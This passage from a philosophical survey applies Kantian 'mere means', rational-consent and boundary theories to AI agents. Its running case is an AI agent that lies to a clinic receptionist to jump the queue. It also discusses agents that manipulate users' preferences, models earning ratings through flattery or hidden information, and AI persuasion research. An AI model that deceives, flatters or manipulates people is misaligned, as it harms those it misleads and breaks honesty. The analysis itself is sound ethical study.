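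The young men pass the same test, because the hiker can want them to get down safely without giving up anything he cares about. The lie about the party also passes, as long as your wife's sister has no aim that the surprise would frustrate.

But the test condemns fair competition. *Treating Others Merely as Means* (Kerstein 2009) gives the example of trying to win a tennis tournament by defeating an opponent. You use your opponent because you need him to play against you. Your proximate end is to win first place. He cannot share that end, because he wants the only first place himself and would not give up his ambition just because he knew what your victory would mean. So the test implies that you treat him merely as a means, even if you keep every rule.

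The test also doesn't consider whether the person's own aim is decent. Suppose a bus driver wants above all to keep a former friend from getting to work. She boards his bus in a winter hat, and he drives her there without recognising her. He could not rationally share her end of getting to work, but she has hardly wronged him by taking the bus.

Kerstein makes an exception for people who cannot share your end because they are themselves using someone, when they cannot reasonably believe that their victim could consent or share *their* end. If you push one of two muggers into the other to escape, the exception covers him, since he cannot share your end of escaping because he is trying to rob you. It does not cover the bus driver, who uses nobody in order to make his former friend late.

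### Combining shared ends with consent

One could combine the tests, since they fail in different cases. On the combined test, you use someone merely as a means if they could not have stopped you by refusing and also cannot share your proximate end, in Kerstein's sense of "cannot share". The tennis player then does not use her opponent merely as a means, because the opponent could have stayed out of the tournament. Nor does the passer-by who gives CPR use the collapsed jogger merely as a means, because the jogger can share the end of staying alive. The lender, the mugging victim, and the man whom one person drugs and another assaults meet both conditions, so the test counts them as used merely as means.

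Van der Graaf and van Delden (2012), in *On using people merely as a means in clinical research*, also combine consent and end sharing, but to show when using someone is acceptable. Medical research often benefits future patients while exposing participants to discomforts they would not face in ordinary care. Van der Graaf and van Delden argue that researchers do not use participants merely as means if the participants have sufficient reasons to consent and can share the researchers' ends. For example, a participant who wants a treatment for her disease to be developed can share much of the researchers' purpose.

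The combined test is still too lenient towards people who lie for a cause their victim supports. Suppose a fundraiser invents a rich donor and tells a woman that this donor will double whatever she gives to a children's hospital. She can easily spare the money, and she wants the hospital to have it. She could not refuse the deception, but she can share the fundraiser's end, so his lie passes the test. Yet she would have good reason to be angry. An AI agent that tells a user comforting lies to get him to exercise raises the same problem, because he may share its end completely.

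### Does the test explain the wrong or presuppose it?

Papadaki's account gets the right results only by assuming that we know people's rights. Fahmy's account goes further by making the breach of a duty to a person part of the definition of using them merely as a means. The young men owe the hiker no duty to announce themselves, and a tennis player owes her opponent no duty to let him win, but the fundraiser owes the donor the truth.

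These verdicts are good, but they depend on moral judgments we supplied ourselves. We can't explain why it is wrong to trick the donor by saying that the fundraiser uses her merely as a means, because we had to know that he owed her the truth before we could say that. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related point that such accounts are only as informative as the moral notions they rely on.

Fahmy accepts that we must know some of the duties people owe each other before we can identify when someone is used merely as a means, just as we must to identify wrongful coercion. She derives these duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end. Your consent can release people from some of them, such as the duty to leave your property alone, but not from others, such as the duty to respect you as an equal. Someone who humiliates you for his own purposes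 can therefore use you merely as a means even if you agreed.

This defence is coherent, but it gives up what made the end-sharing test attractive. Kerstein's reading refers only to what people want and what they would give up, so it could in principle explain to someone with no views about rights why the false promise is wrong. But it also implies that the tennis player acts wrongly. The combined test avoids this result by taking into account whether her opponent could refuse, which is also a non-moral fact. That makes it the best of the tests meant to explain the wrong, though it misses some cases, as the fundraiser shows.

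### A formal model of means and ends

An engineer who wants an AI agent to respect any of this needs a test that a program can run. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, proposed one for the Formula of Humanity. They ask whether the agent's goals include something good for the affected person, rather than whether that person could adopt the agent's goal.

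They describe a situation by a causal model in which every statement is true or false. If you press a switch to read a book, the equations are:

```
lightOn     := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken
canReadBook := lightOn
```

Suppose a light comes on if you press the switch and the bulb is not broken, and you can read if the light is on. In the model, pressing the switch is an action, the state of the bulb is a background condition, and the light and the reading are consequences. The model also lists the goals of each action and the people one must consider, and records whether each action and consequence affects each person positively, negatively or not at all.

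One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Lindner and Bentzen can then define when an action *a* treats a person *p* as an end or as a means, where *v* is either the action itself or one of its consequences:

```
End(p):            some goal of a affects p positively,
                   and no goal of a affects p negatively
Means(p), narrow:  a causes some v that affects p,
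                   and v causes a goal of a
Means(p), wide:    a causes some v that affects p

a is permitted if and only if, for every p, Means(p) implies End(p)
```

On the narrow reading, you treat someone as a means if you affect them as a step toward your goal. The wide reading counts any effect your action has on them, including side effects.

In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see how thrilled Alice is. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness.

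```
aliceHappy := giveFlowers
celiaHappy := aliceHappy
goal        = {celiaHappy}
```

Giving Alice the flowers affects her by making her happy. Her happiness makes Celia happy, which is Bob's goal, so he treats Alice as a means even on the narrow reading. But Celia's happiness is his only goal and does nothing for Alice, so he does not treat Alice as an end. The action is therefore forbidden, although it makes both women happy and harms nobody. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, he is permitted to give her the same flowers.

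Lindner and Bentzen see this as a distinctive feature of Kant's principle, since a utilitarian would not object to the flowers. The principle is also very demanding. They note that when you take a taxi, your goals must include the driver's earnings, and when you defend yourself against a murderer, they must include his staying out of jail. The end sharing test demands less in the taxi case, because it requires only that the driver *could* share the aim of getting you to your destination.

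The two readings give different results for a runaway tram that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one man. The five survive because the tram leaves their track, and the man's death causes none of the agent's goals, so on the narrow reading the agent does not treat him as a means. On the wide reading the agent does, because diverting the tram kills him, and the principle forbids diverting it because none of the agent's goals benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen let whoever builds the model choose the reading.

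Lindner and Bentzen present their work as a proof of principle and point out some of its limits. Their definition of a cause cannot handle pre-emption, as in the case of the drone and the refugees. The model also permits a talented person to waste his gifts, which Kant thought wrong. It initially permits someone to watch a stranger drown, because he doesn't use her, so they add a rule that, among permitted actions, one should choose an action whose goals benefit the most people.

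A software library called HERA implements the principle. A user writes a file listing the actions, consequences, goals and affected people, and the program returns a verdict. The user makes most of the difficult judgements when writing that file. The definition of an end does not require the action to help achieve the goal that is supposed to benefit the person.

Later work has taken other approaches. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) applies the Formula of Humanity to fairness metrics, which are numerical measures of whether a system treats people fairly. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells you to act only on principles you could will to become universal laws. Lindner and Bentzen had described formalising that formula as an open problem. The Kantian constitution that Del Pinal and colleagues used to train language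 models needs no hand-built causal model, but it leaves the trained system to judge what counts as using a person as an instrument.

### The receptionist's aims and the patient's place in the model

Whether the receptionist in the clinic case could share the AI agent's end depends on how we describe that end. If the end is for the user to see a doctor on Tuesday, she has no objection to it, and one might say that the lie is only the agent's method, since an honest call would have suited the agent just as well if it had worked. But the user's case was not urgent, so the end can also be described as getting an early appointment for someone with no claim to jump the queue. If she is trying to keep early appointments for the patients who need them most, she cannot rationally pursue both that aim and the agent's.

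This result depends on her caring about her job. A receptionist who only wants to finish her shift has no aim that the agent frustrates, so on Kerstein's reading she could share its end. Korsgaard's reading does better here, because the lie prevents even an indifferent receptionist from choosing whether to help someone jump the queue. Papadaki's amendment adds that she must have a right to make this choice, and she plausibly does if the clinic has put her in charge of the calendar.

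The displaced patient could not share the agent's end either, since he wants to be seen on Tuesday himself. But the test applies only to people whom somebody uses, so it does not say whether he has a complaint. The wide reading of Lindner and Bentzen's principle does cover him. A simple model of the case has these equations:

```
believes := lie         (the receptionist believes the case is urgent)
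moved    := believes    (the patient moves to Friday)
tuesday  := believes    (the user gets Tuesday)
goal      = {tuesday}
```

Suppose the false belief is bad for the receptionist and the move is bad for the patient. The belief leads to the goal, and the goal does nothing for the receptionist, so the lie is forbidden on her account under both readings. The patient's move does not cause the goal in this model, so he counts only under the wide reading, where the lie is forbidden on his account too.

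However, the model leaves out that Tuesday was full. The user gets the appointment only if the patient gives it up, so the last equation should be `tuesday := believes ∧ moved`. The patient's move is then a cause of the goal, so he is a means even on the narrow reading. By the same reasoning, the spectator whom the usher pushes aside to reach the falling child is also a means, and the push is forbidden unless one of the usher's goals is good for the spectator. The narrow reading therefore cannot distinguish using a person from removing an obstacle, which Kerstein's later definition of use was meant to do.

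It would be strange to say the agent uses the patient merely as a means just because it affects him. Kleingeld raises this objection to readings of Kant that extend the phrase to everyone affected. If you never help anyone and ignore a drowning man's cries, you treat him terribly, but you don't use him. Lindner and Bentzen themselves say the wide reading is further from the everyday idea of a means. The wide reading makes more sense as a separate demand that an agent's goals include something good for each person it affects.

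Even so, the demand protects only people the agent knows about, because the model represents only what the agent considers possible. If the agent doesn't check whether Tuesday is full, its model won't include any patient it displaces. A developer could therefore get more actions approved by building an agent that knows less.

The wide reading also forbids the honest call from the woman with chest pain. Her call moves the patient to Friday just as the lie does, and her goal of seeing a doctor does nothing for him. She could satisfy the principle by also aiming to get him a good appointment on Friday. But the lying agent could adopt that goal too, and the principle would then permit its lie as far as the treatment of the patient is concerned.

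## Rational endorsement: what the person would have reason to accept

The displaced patient seems to have no complaint when the clinic moves him to make room for the woman with chest pain, even if he would have refused out of sheer stubbornness. One explanation is that he has sufficient reason to accept the delay. Rational endorsement is the condition that a person would have sufficient reason to accept how someone treats them, whether or not anyone asks them. Unlike the tests for using someone merely as a means, it covers everyone an action affects, including people whom an AI agent neither uses nor speaks to.

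### Parfit's consent principle

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, reaches this condition by rejecting a simpler one, which he calls the Veto Principle. On this principle, it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not consent, or would not consent if they had the chance. Parfit thinks this is clearly false. Without a man's consent, you may marry the person he loves, recommend that a publisher reject his book, or take the last life jacket he was hoping to reach. And when an act affects several people, there may be nothing they would all agree to, in which case the principle implies that whatever we do is wrong.

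Parfit suggests another reading of Kant's claim that the deceived lender "cannot possibly agree" to the false promise. People who say "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal" have usually had the chance to consent, and mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse. On this reading, it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not *rationally* consent. Parfit later defended a version of this principle in *On What Matters*, which *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) quotes. This version says that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they would lack sufficient reasons to consent "in the act-affecting sense", that is, if they had the power to decide whether the act goes ahead.

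The principle depends heavily on what counts as a reason. If people had reason to accept only what was good for them, it would forbid almost any act that left someone worse off. Parfit thinks that our reasons come from facts about what is worth caring about, and that other people's well-being is worth caring about as much as our own. In his view, we often have sufficient reason to do either what is best for ourselves or what is best for everyone, so either choice would be rational. He also assumes that the person knows all the relevant facts.

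In Parfit's main example, you and a stranger called Black are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You could rationally choose to save your leg, but you could also rationally choose to save Black's life, since dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black, who is young and can expect a good life, could not rationally choose to die so that you keep your leg. Saving Black is therefore the only act you could both rationally consent to, and the rescuers ought to do it even if you object.

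One objection is that nobody could rationally consent to being treated in some way *without their consent*. If so, the Veto Principle would follow after all. A rapist cannot defend himself by saying that his victim would have had good enough reasons to sleep with him. Parfit responds by asking whether people could rationally have given irrevocable consent in advance. They could seldom do this for sex, because their willingness at the time makes such a difference to what happens to them. But before the discovery of anaesthetics, patients could rationally agree to let a surgeon continue even if they begged him to stop. In the wreckage, you could tell the rescuers to save Black even if you later change your mind.

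### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Thomas Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies to principles for everyone's behaviour. An act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply the test, we compare the burdens people would bear if everyone were free to act in a certain way with those they would bear if nobody were. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would give somebody else a much stronger objection.

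Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a technician's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as the technician's, however many are watching. Similarly, an AI agent could not justify badly hurting one person on the grounds that it saved a million users a few seconds each.

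Formosa requires actual consent, except when people are not competent to give it or when consent is rationally required or forbidden. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone might be rationally required to consent to what will save his life, and rationally forbidden to consent to becoming a slave. The exception for forbidden consent is puzzling because it seems to imply that a man who enslaves an unwilling woman does *not* use her merely as a means. Presumably the idea is that slavery is wrong whether or not she consents.

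The three views agree when one person's small loss prevents another's large one. Suppose a man collapses in a café, and you grab a stranger's phone from the table to call an ambulance. The stranger has ample reason to accept losing the phone for a few minutes, so Parfit's principle does not forbid taking it. The stranger also could not reasonably reject a principle that allows taking it, since the man on the floor would have a far stronger objection to a principle that forbade it. If taking the phone counts as using the stranger, Formosa can say that reason required the stranger to agree.

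The views give different answers when the loss is larger. Suppose the rescuers can save Black only by wedging your leg under a falling beam, which crushes it. Your loss and Black's gain are the same as in the original case. If you could rationally give up your leg there, it seems you could here too, so Parfit's principle does not forbid crushing it. Crushing it could still be wrong, since Parfit describes only one way in which an act can be wrong. On Formosa's view, the rescuers use you merely as a means, because you are competent and reason does not require you to give up a leg. Scanlon could say that people may reasonably reject a principle that lets strangers use their bodies whenever somebody else would gain more. That explanation seems the most convincing, but it assumes that your leg is yours in a way that the rescuers' help is not.

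### Can an agreement nobody made bind anyone?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. If you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, before you learned that it was valuable, that doesn't entitle me to buy it for $100 on Wednesday. In a related objection, the philosophers Hurley and Weinberg say that Parfit misrepresents the role of consent when he argues that certain people would consent to what was done to them and thereby waive their claims.

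This is a good objection to treating hypothetical consent as a substitute for actual consent. An agent may not take $50 from a stranger's account just because she would have had sufficient reason to donate it. But Parfit and Scanlon need not claim that she has promised anything. They can say that she has a complaint if she would have had good reason to refuse, without also saying that her reasons to agree give the agent a right to proceed.

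Another worry is that we don't need imagined consent to explain why an act is wrong. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* recounts Parfit's discussion of this objection in *On What Matters*. His critics say that what matters is the various facts that give people reason to refuse a wrong act, rather than that they could not rationally consent to it. If somebody breaks your arm, you will complain about the pain and the broken arm, but probably not that you lacked sufficient reason to consent.

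The critics seem right about a broken arm, but the test is more useful when people's interests conflict, because it makes us compare their reasons even though it doesn't create them. In the wreckage, you have a reason to refuse because you will lose a leg, and that reason by itself might seem to show that the rescuers wrong you. We reach a different conclusion only by asking whether you could still reasonably accept the loss given what would happen to Black.

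### A version for machines

To apply Parfit's principle, an AI agent would have to judge how strong people's reasons are. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, propose a rule that requires it to judge only whether people's plans are compatible. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action belongs to a conditional plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Under their rule, an agent violates other people's autonomy if it adopts a plan that it is rationally required to believe will interfere with theirs. Interfering with an unethical plan does not count as a violation, because they hold that such a plan has no coherent rationale.

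For an agent *a* and one other person *b*, the condition for a violation is:

```
□ P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(b) )   ∧   □ ( A₁(a) ↪ ¬A₂(b) )
```

Here C₁ and C₂ are the reasons in the two plans, and A₁ and A₂ are the actions. P means that something is physically possible, □ means that *a* would be irrational to deny something, and ↪ ¬ means that one action interferes with the other. So there is a violation only if *a* must believe both that the two plans could apply at the same time and that its own action would then interfere with the other.

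Whether an action interferes with a plan depends on the plan's conditions. If you plan to cross the road when no car is coming, I interfere with your plan by dragging you back from an empty road, but not by dragging you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because you never planned to cross in front of a car.

Hooker and Kim work through the case of a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. One patient refuses to take hers at the prescribed time, which will make her less comfortable but do no harm. Other researchers had assumed that the system would violate her autonomy if it told a supervisor. Hooker and Kim disagree, because she may *prefer* that the supervisor not know, but telling him does not stop her from doing anything. They then change the case so that patients whom the system reports lose certain privileges, and they consider three plans:

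```
system:      consented ∧ ¬tookMedicine                    ⇒ notify
patient, 1:  tookMedicine ∧ wantsPrivilege                ⇒ usePrivilege
patient, 2:  ¬consented ∧ ¬tookMedicine ∧ wantsPrivilege  ⇒ usePrivilege
```

Notifying the supervisor would stop a patient from using the privilege. But the system's plan cannot apply together with the patient's plan 1, because she cannot both have taken the medicine and not have taken it. It cannot apply with plan 2 either, because she cannot both have consented and not have consented. The system therefore respects her autonomy. If its designer deletes the word `consented` from the system's plan, that plan can apply together with plan 2, and the system violates the autonomy of any patient who has plan 2.

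*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) requires the patient's consent to be real and informed, but makes an exception for consent that someone's own conduct implies. You may tie up a burglar who is wrecking your house if you must rationally believe that he would tie you up if you were wrecking his. He already accepts the plan of restraining people in such circumstances, and reasons that are valid for him are valid for you. This idea is narrower than Parfit's because it depends on what the burglar would do, not on what he has reason to accept. Oddly, it gives a burglar who would never tie anybody up more protection than a ruthless one, because he has not implicitly consented.

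Hooker and Kim's rule avoids hard questions about the strength of reasons, but it protects only what people plan to do. An agent could secretly read a stranger's letters without interfering with any of her plans. Hooker and Kim would have to explain why this is wrong by another of their principles, such as their requirement that an agent's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Humans still have to work out what people's plans are. Hooker and Kim accept this, and they treat the programmer as the one who acts ethically or unethically.

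### Agents that infer what people want

Many computer scientists would rather have an agent learn what people want than program it with rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an agent could learn to serve. Three of them are easy to confuse with what a person has reason to accept.

One option is to go by the person's actual preferences, as their behaviour reveals them. An agent can observe this behaviour, but many sets of preferences fit it, and how someone acts day to day is a poor guide to what they would want in an emergency. People also want things that harm them, such as another cigarette, and they have preferences about other people's private lives that deserve no weight. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to terms with deprivation.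 If an agent learned that a poor patient never complains about waiting, it might always choose hers when an appointment has to be moved.

An AI agent could instead serve a person's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well about how to get what they want. This corrects many mistakes, but as Gabriel notes, a well-informed and efficient person can still want to hurt others. Some philosophers, including Parfit, think that rationality also requires worthwhile goals, so that it would be irrational to devote your life to counting blades of grass at the expense of your health and friendships. Rational endorsement needs something like this stronger view. Otherwise a well-informed egoist would have no reason to accept the loss of his leg, and Parfit's principle would forbid the rescuers from saving Black. Gabriel worries that people disagree about which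 goals reason requires.

They disagree less about a person's interests, such as health, security, education and friendship. An agent that served these would not help people harm themselves. But it may be in my interest to steal, and Gabriel points out that an account of interests does not settle how to weigh one person's against another's. An interest also differs from a reason to accept something. The displaced patient has an interest in keeping his Tuesday appointment, even when he has sufficient reason to give it up.

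These distinctions matter for a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that AI agents should try to learn people's preferences about how their whole lives go, and remain uncertain about what those preferences are, rather than pursue fixed objectives, which we are bad at specifying. In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) objects with the case of a patient who declines a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows that the treatment would serve her overall good. Wright thinks that Russell's agent would risk concluding that she "really" wants the treatment, and forcing or manipulating her into it. If she also strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the agent would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine.

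On Wright's view, the patient is giving in to fear, as people often do, rather than being misinformed. A Kantian agent would assume that she wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but it would not assume that she has chosen the treatment. It would first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear. Russell's agent might help her in the same way, but according to Wright it would value her choice only as a means to her overall good.

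Russell can reply that an agent that is uncertain about our ends always has some incentive to ask us before it acts and to let us switch it off, as Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*. The patient's refusal is evidence about what she wants, and the agent cannot assume, as Wright does in the example, that the treatment is best for her. The agent could also learn that most people care a great deal about making their own medical decisions.

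This answers the worry about force in most real cases, since an agent will rarely know someone's overall good. But it makes the patient's protection depend on the agent's doubt. If the agent became nearly certain that she would be glad of the treatment, it would have little reason to ask her, whereas Wright's patient wants her refusal to count as more than evidence.

The same case is a problem for Parfit's principle. A fearful patient could rationally agree in advance to let doctors treat her whatever she says later, as patients did before anaesthetics, so the principle does not forbid forcing treatment on her. Parfit notes that when an act affects only one person, we may believe we should follow her choice even if it is irrational. Formosa's exception for consent that reason requires could be abused in the same way. Rational endorsement works best for settling conflicts between people, and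 it is a poor justification for overruling someone about her own body. It fits better when a patient cannot decide and others must predict what she would choose.

### Endorsement that the agent produced

An agent can also get someone's endorsement by changing the person. If a patient doesn't want to wait until Friday, the agent could find out what he will accept, or it could persuade him that waiting is good for him.

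*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024), studies this formally. Engineers usually describe what a person wants with a single reward function, which scores an agent's actions. In this paper, the function depends on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The agent can alter θ.

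In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins with a normal outlook and would never want to see them, but seeing some turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, it gets the highest total by converting him whenever it has at least three steps, since three exposures give −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

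Using only Bob's final opinion is worse. The system then has a reason to convert him even if it can act only once, since the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues think a standard way of training language models resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can earn a good rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

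A system that goes by what the person wanted at the start can also serve them badly. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and it would convert him again if he began to have doubts. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates, and keeps him there.

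Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can lead to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious ones requires the agent's policy, π, to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every state of mind the person could reach:

```
EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)   for every θ
```

Here EU_θ is the expected total score as the person would judge it in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The condition gives each of a person's possible selves something like a veto, and it has the same drawback as Parfit's Veto Principle. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the condition.

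Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable. If the story is about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people will side with the later self. The deciding factor seems to be whether the person has come to appreciate something worthwhile. On Parfit's view, our reasons come from the facts and not from our desires, so a system cannot give Bob a reason to accept its treatment of him just by making him like it. The child, however, may have had reason to value music all along. This distinction is an advantage over counting approval, although somebody still has to judge which changes are improvements.

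Philosophers have considered approval after the fact in debates about paternalism. The philosopher Chwang quotes a passage that describes parents who overrule a child as making a "wager" that the child will later see they were right. Chwang hopes to revive the idea that later consent can justify interference, but acknowledges that most philosophers consider it "dead in the water". Bob's case shows one reason why, since a parent who wins the wager by indoctrinating the child has not shown that the interference was right.

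*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people can't be relied on to notice when an agent gives them bad reasons. In its four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

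The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Even after coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters remained 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed.

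In a later experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the number of checkable claims the AI made, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. These are correlations, and some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans, so the results do not show that the AI generally persuaded people by misleading them. But they suggest that people who feel that good arguments convinced them often can't tell whether the arguments were good.

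When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who asked people for their approval at the end of a conversation would therefore measure an effect that mostly fades. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, so an agent's effect on a busy receptionist could be quite different.

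### Could the displaced patient accept the delay?

If the woman with chest pain takes the Tuesday appointment, she avoids a serious danger and the displaced patient waits three more days. He has sufficient reason to accept this, but she does not have sufficient reason to accept waiting until Friday so that he can keep his appointment. On Parfit's principle, the clinic should therefore move him. On Scanlon's test, he could not reasonably reject a rule that lets clinics move routine appointments for emergencies, because someone with an emergency would have a much stronger objection to a rule that forbids this. Both views explain why he has no complaint even if he never accepted the clinic's rules.

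When the AI agent lies, its user gains three days and the patient loses three. The user's need is no greater, so giving up Tuesday would be worse for the patient without being better overall. The patient therefore seems to have no sufficient reason to give it up. He might have one if he were the user's friend, but an agent acting for a stranger cannot rely on that.

Calling the patient and talking him into being glad about Friday would make no difference. If the agent did this with false claims about the user's condition, he would accept the delay for a reason that doesn't exist, but Parfit's test assumes that he knows the facts.

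Hooker and Kim's rule gives the same results if we describe the patient's plan as "see the doctor on Tuesday unless someone needs the appointment urgently". The lie interferes with this plan, but the honest call does not. The agent may not know that this particular patient exists, but the rule applies to groups as well as individuals, so it is enough that an agent demanding the earliest appointment at a busy clinic must expect that somebody will have to move.

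The verdicts are less clear if an honest call would also have got the Tuesday appointment, say because the user had a slightly better claim to it than the agent realised. The patient then has sufficient reason to accept the delay, so he has no complaint about it under Parfit's principle. The lie still fails Scanlon's test, because people could reasonably reject a principle that lets callers invent emergencies whenever they might have got the appointment anyway. Callers would often misjudge this, and receptionists would stop believing people who really were in danger. But everyone who might need a doctor has that objection, so it does not show that the agent wronged this patient in particular.

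## Interference with a person's boundaries and power to act

Several of the earlier tests work only if we already know what belongs to a person. It seems wrong for rescuers to crush your leg to save Black, because the leg is yours. But a woman may stand in a man's shadow without asking, because he has no claim to it. A person's boundary separates what belongs to them (their body, mind and sphere of choice) from everything else. Some AI safety researchers hope to define boundaries mathematically, so that an AI agent could respect them without a theory of rights.

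### Inside, outside and the leaks between them

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses the term for cells and countries as well as people. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the interior. For a person, this would include thoughts and organs.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
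- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside world mainly controls, such as what reaches the eyes and ears.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

If a boundary were perfect, the environment would affect the interior only through P, and the interior would affect the environment only through A. Real boundaries leak, so Critch defines a measure of leakage in each direction:

```
Infil(φ) = Agg_t  I( V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )
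Exfil(φ) = Agg_t  I( P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )
```

I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, which is how many bits of information about X you would gain by learning Y if you already knew Z. φ (phi) is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and Agg combines the results for all times t, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is therefore how much knowing the environment would help us predict a person's next thoughts and actions if we already knew their present thoughts, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same thing in the other direction. A machine that read your mind without waiting for you to speak or move would cause exfiltration, so this measure is clearly related to privacy.

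Suppose someone in your environment flips a fair coin at every moment, and a device in your head sets one bit of your mind to match it. An observer who knew only your present thoughts and perceptions would have one bit of uncertainty about that bit's next value, and learning how the coin landed would remove it. Now suppose you look at the coin instead. The result still reaches your mind, one step later, but an observer who knows what you have seen can already predict your next thought and would learn nothing more about it from the coin.

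```
device:  V_{t+1} = E_t                      infiltration = 1 − 0 = 1 bit
sight:   P_{t+1} = E_t,   V_{t+1} = P_t     infiltration = 0 − 0 = 0 bits
```

These results depend on φ. If the coin always lands heads, the device puts the same bit into your mind every time, and infiltration falls to 0, because a bit that never varies carries no information. An AI agent that reliably implanted one belief in everybody could escape detection for the same reason. We can avoid this by including histories in which the agent behaves differently, but somebody has to choose those histories, much as they have to choose the default for measuring harm.

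In Critch's account, something can cross a living system's boundary without violating it. He describes each living system by a decision rule, which predicts its next interior state and action from its present interior and boundary. In his example, two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey opens up according to that rule, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

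Critch considers boundaries more fundamental than preferences, partly because observers can more easily agree about flows of information than about what somebody wants. He also speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. His example of a good code for a powerful non-human institution is the Belmont Report, which sets out how scientists in the US should treat the people they study and makes respect for autonomy a central principle.

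### Could respect for boundaries keep people safe?

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, wanted to use boundaries to avoid teaching an AI everything that humans value. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes. Under this hypothesis, humans can list features they understand such that humanity will very probably survive if an AI keeps them all close to zero, and keeping them there is feasible. He hoped that violations of people's boundaries would make up most of the list.

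The hypothesis is modest in some ways. It concerns humanity's survival, so an AI could satisfy it and still wrong many people. It also wouldn't require an AI to cure cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary, though it would require the AI not to spread a pandemic. davidad, the hypothesis's best-known defender, accepts that engineers would have to add some positive goals, such as clean water, food and breathable air. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he left the British government's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026 and now pursues an approach based on moral realism, though this change doesn't refute the hypothesis.

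An AI that protected people's skin from every cut would stop surgeons from operating. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad discusses a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. He says people need "boundary protocols" by which they can open their own boundaries, but he does not see how to work out the mathematics. Critch's example of the two organisms suggests that the knife does not violate the patient's boundary if the patient's own decision-making led to the operation. This is plausible, but it brings back the earlier questions about consent, such as whether a patient really decided when she was desperate or the surgeon had lied to her.

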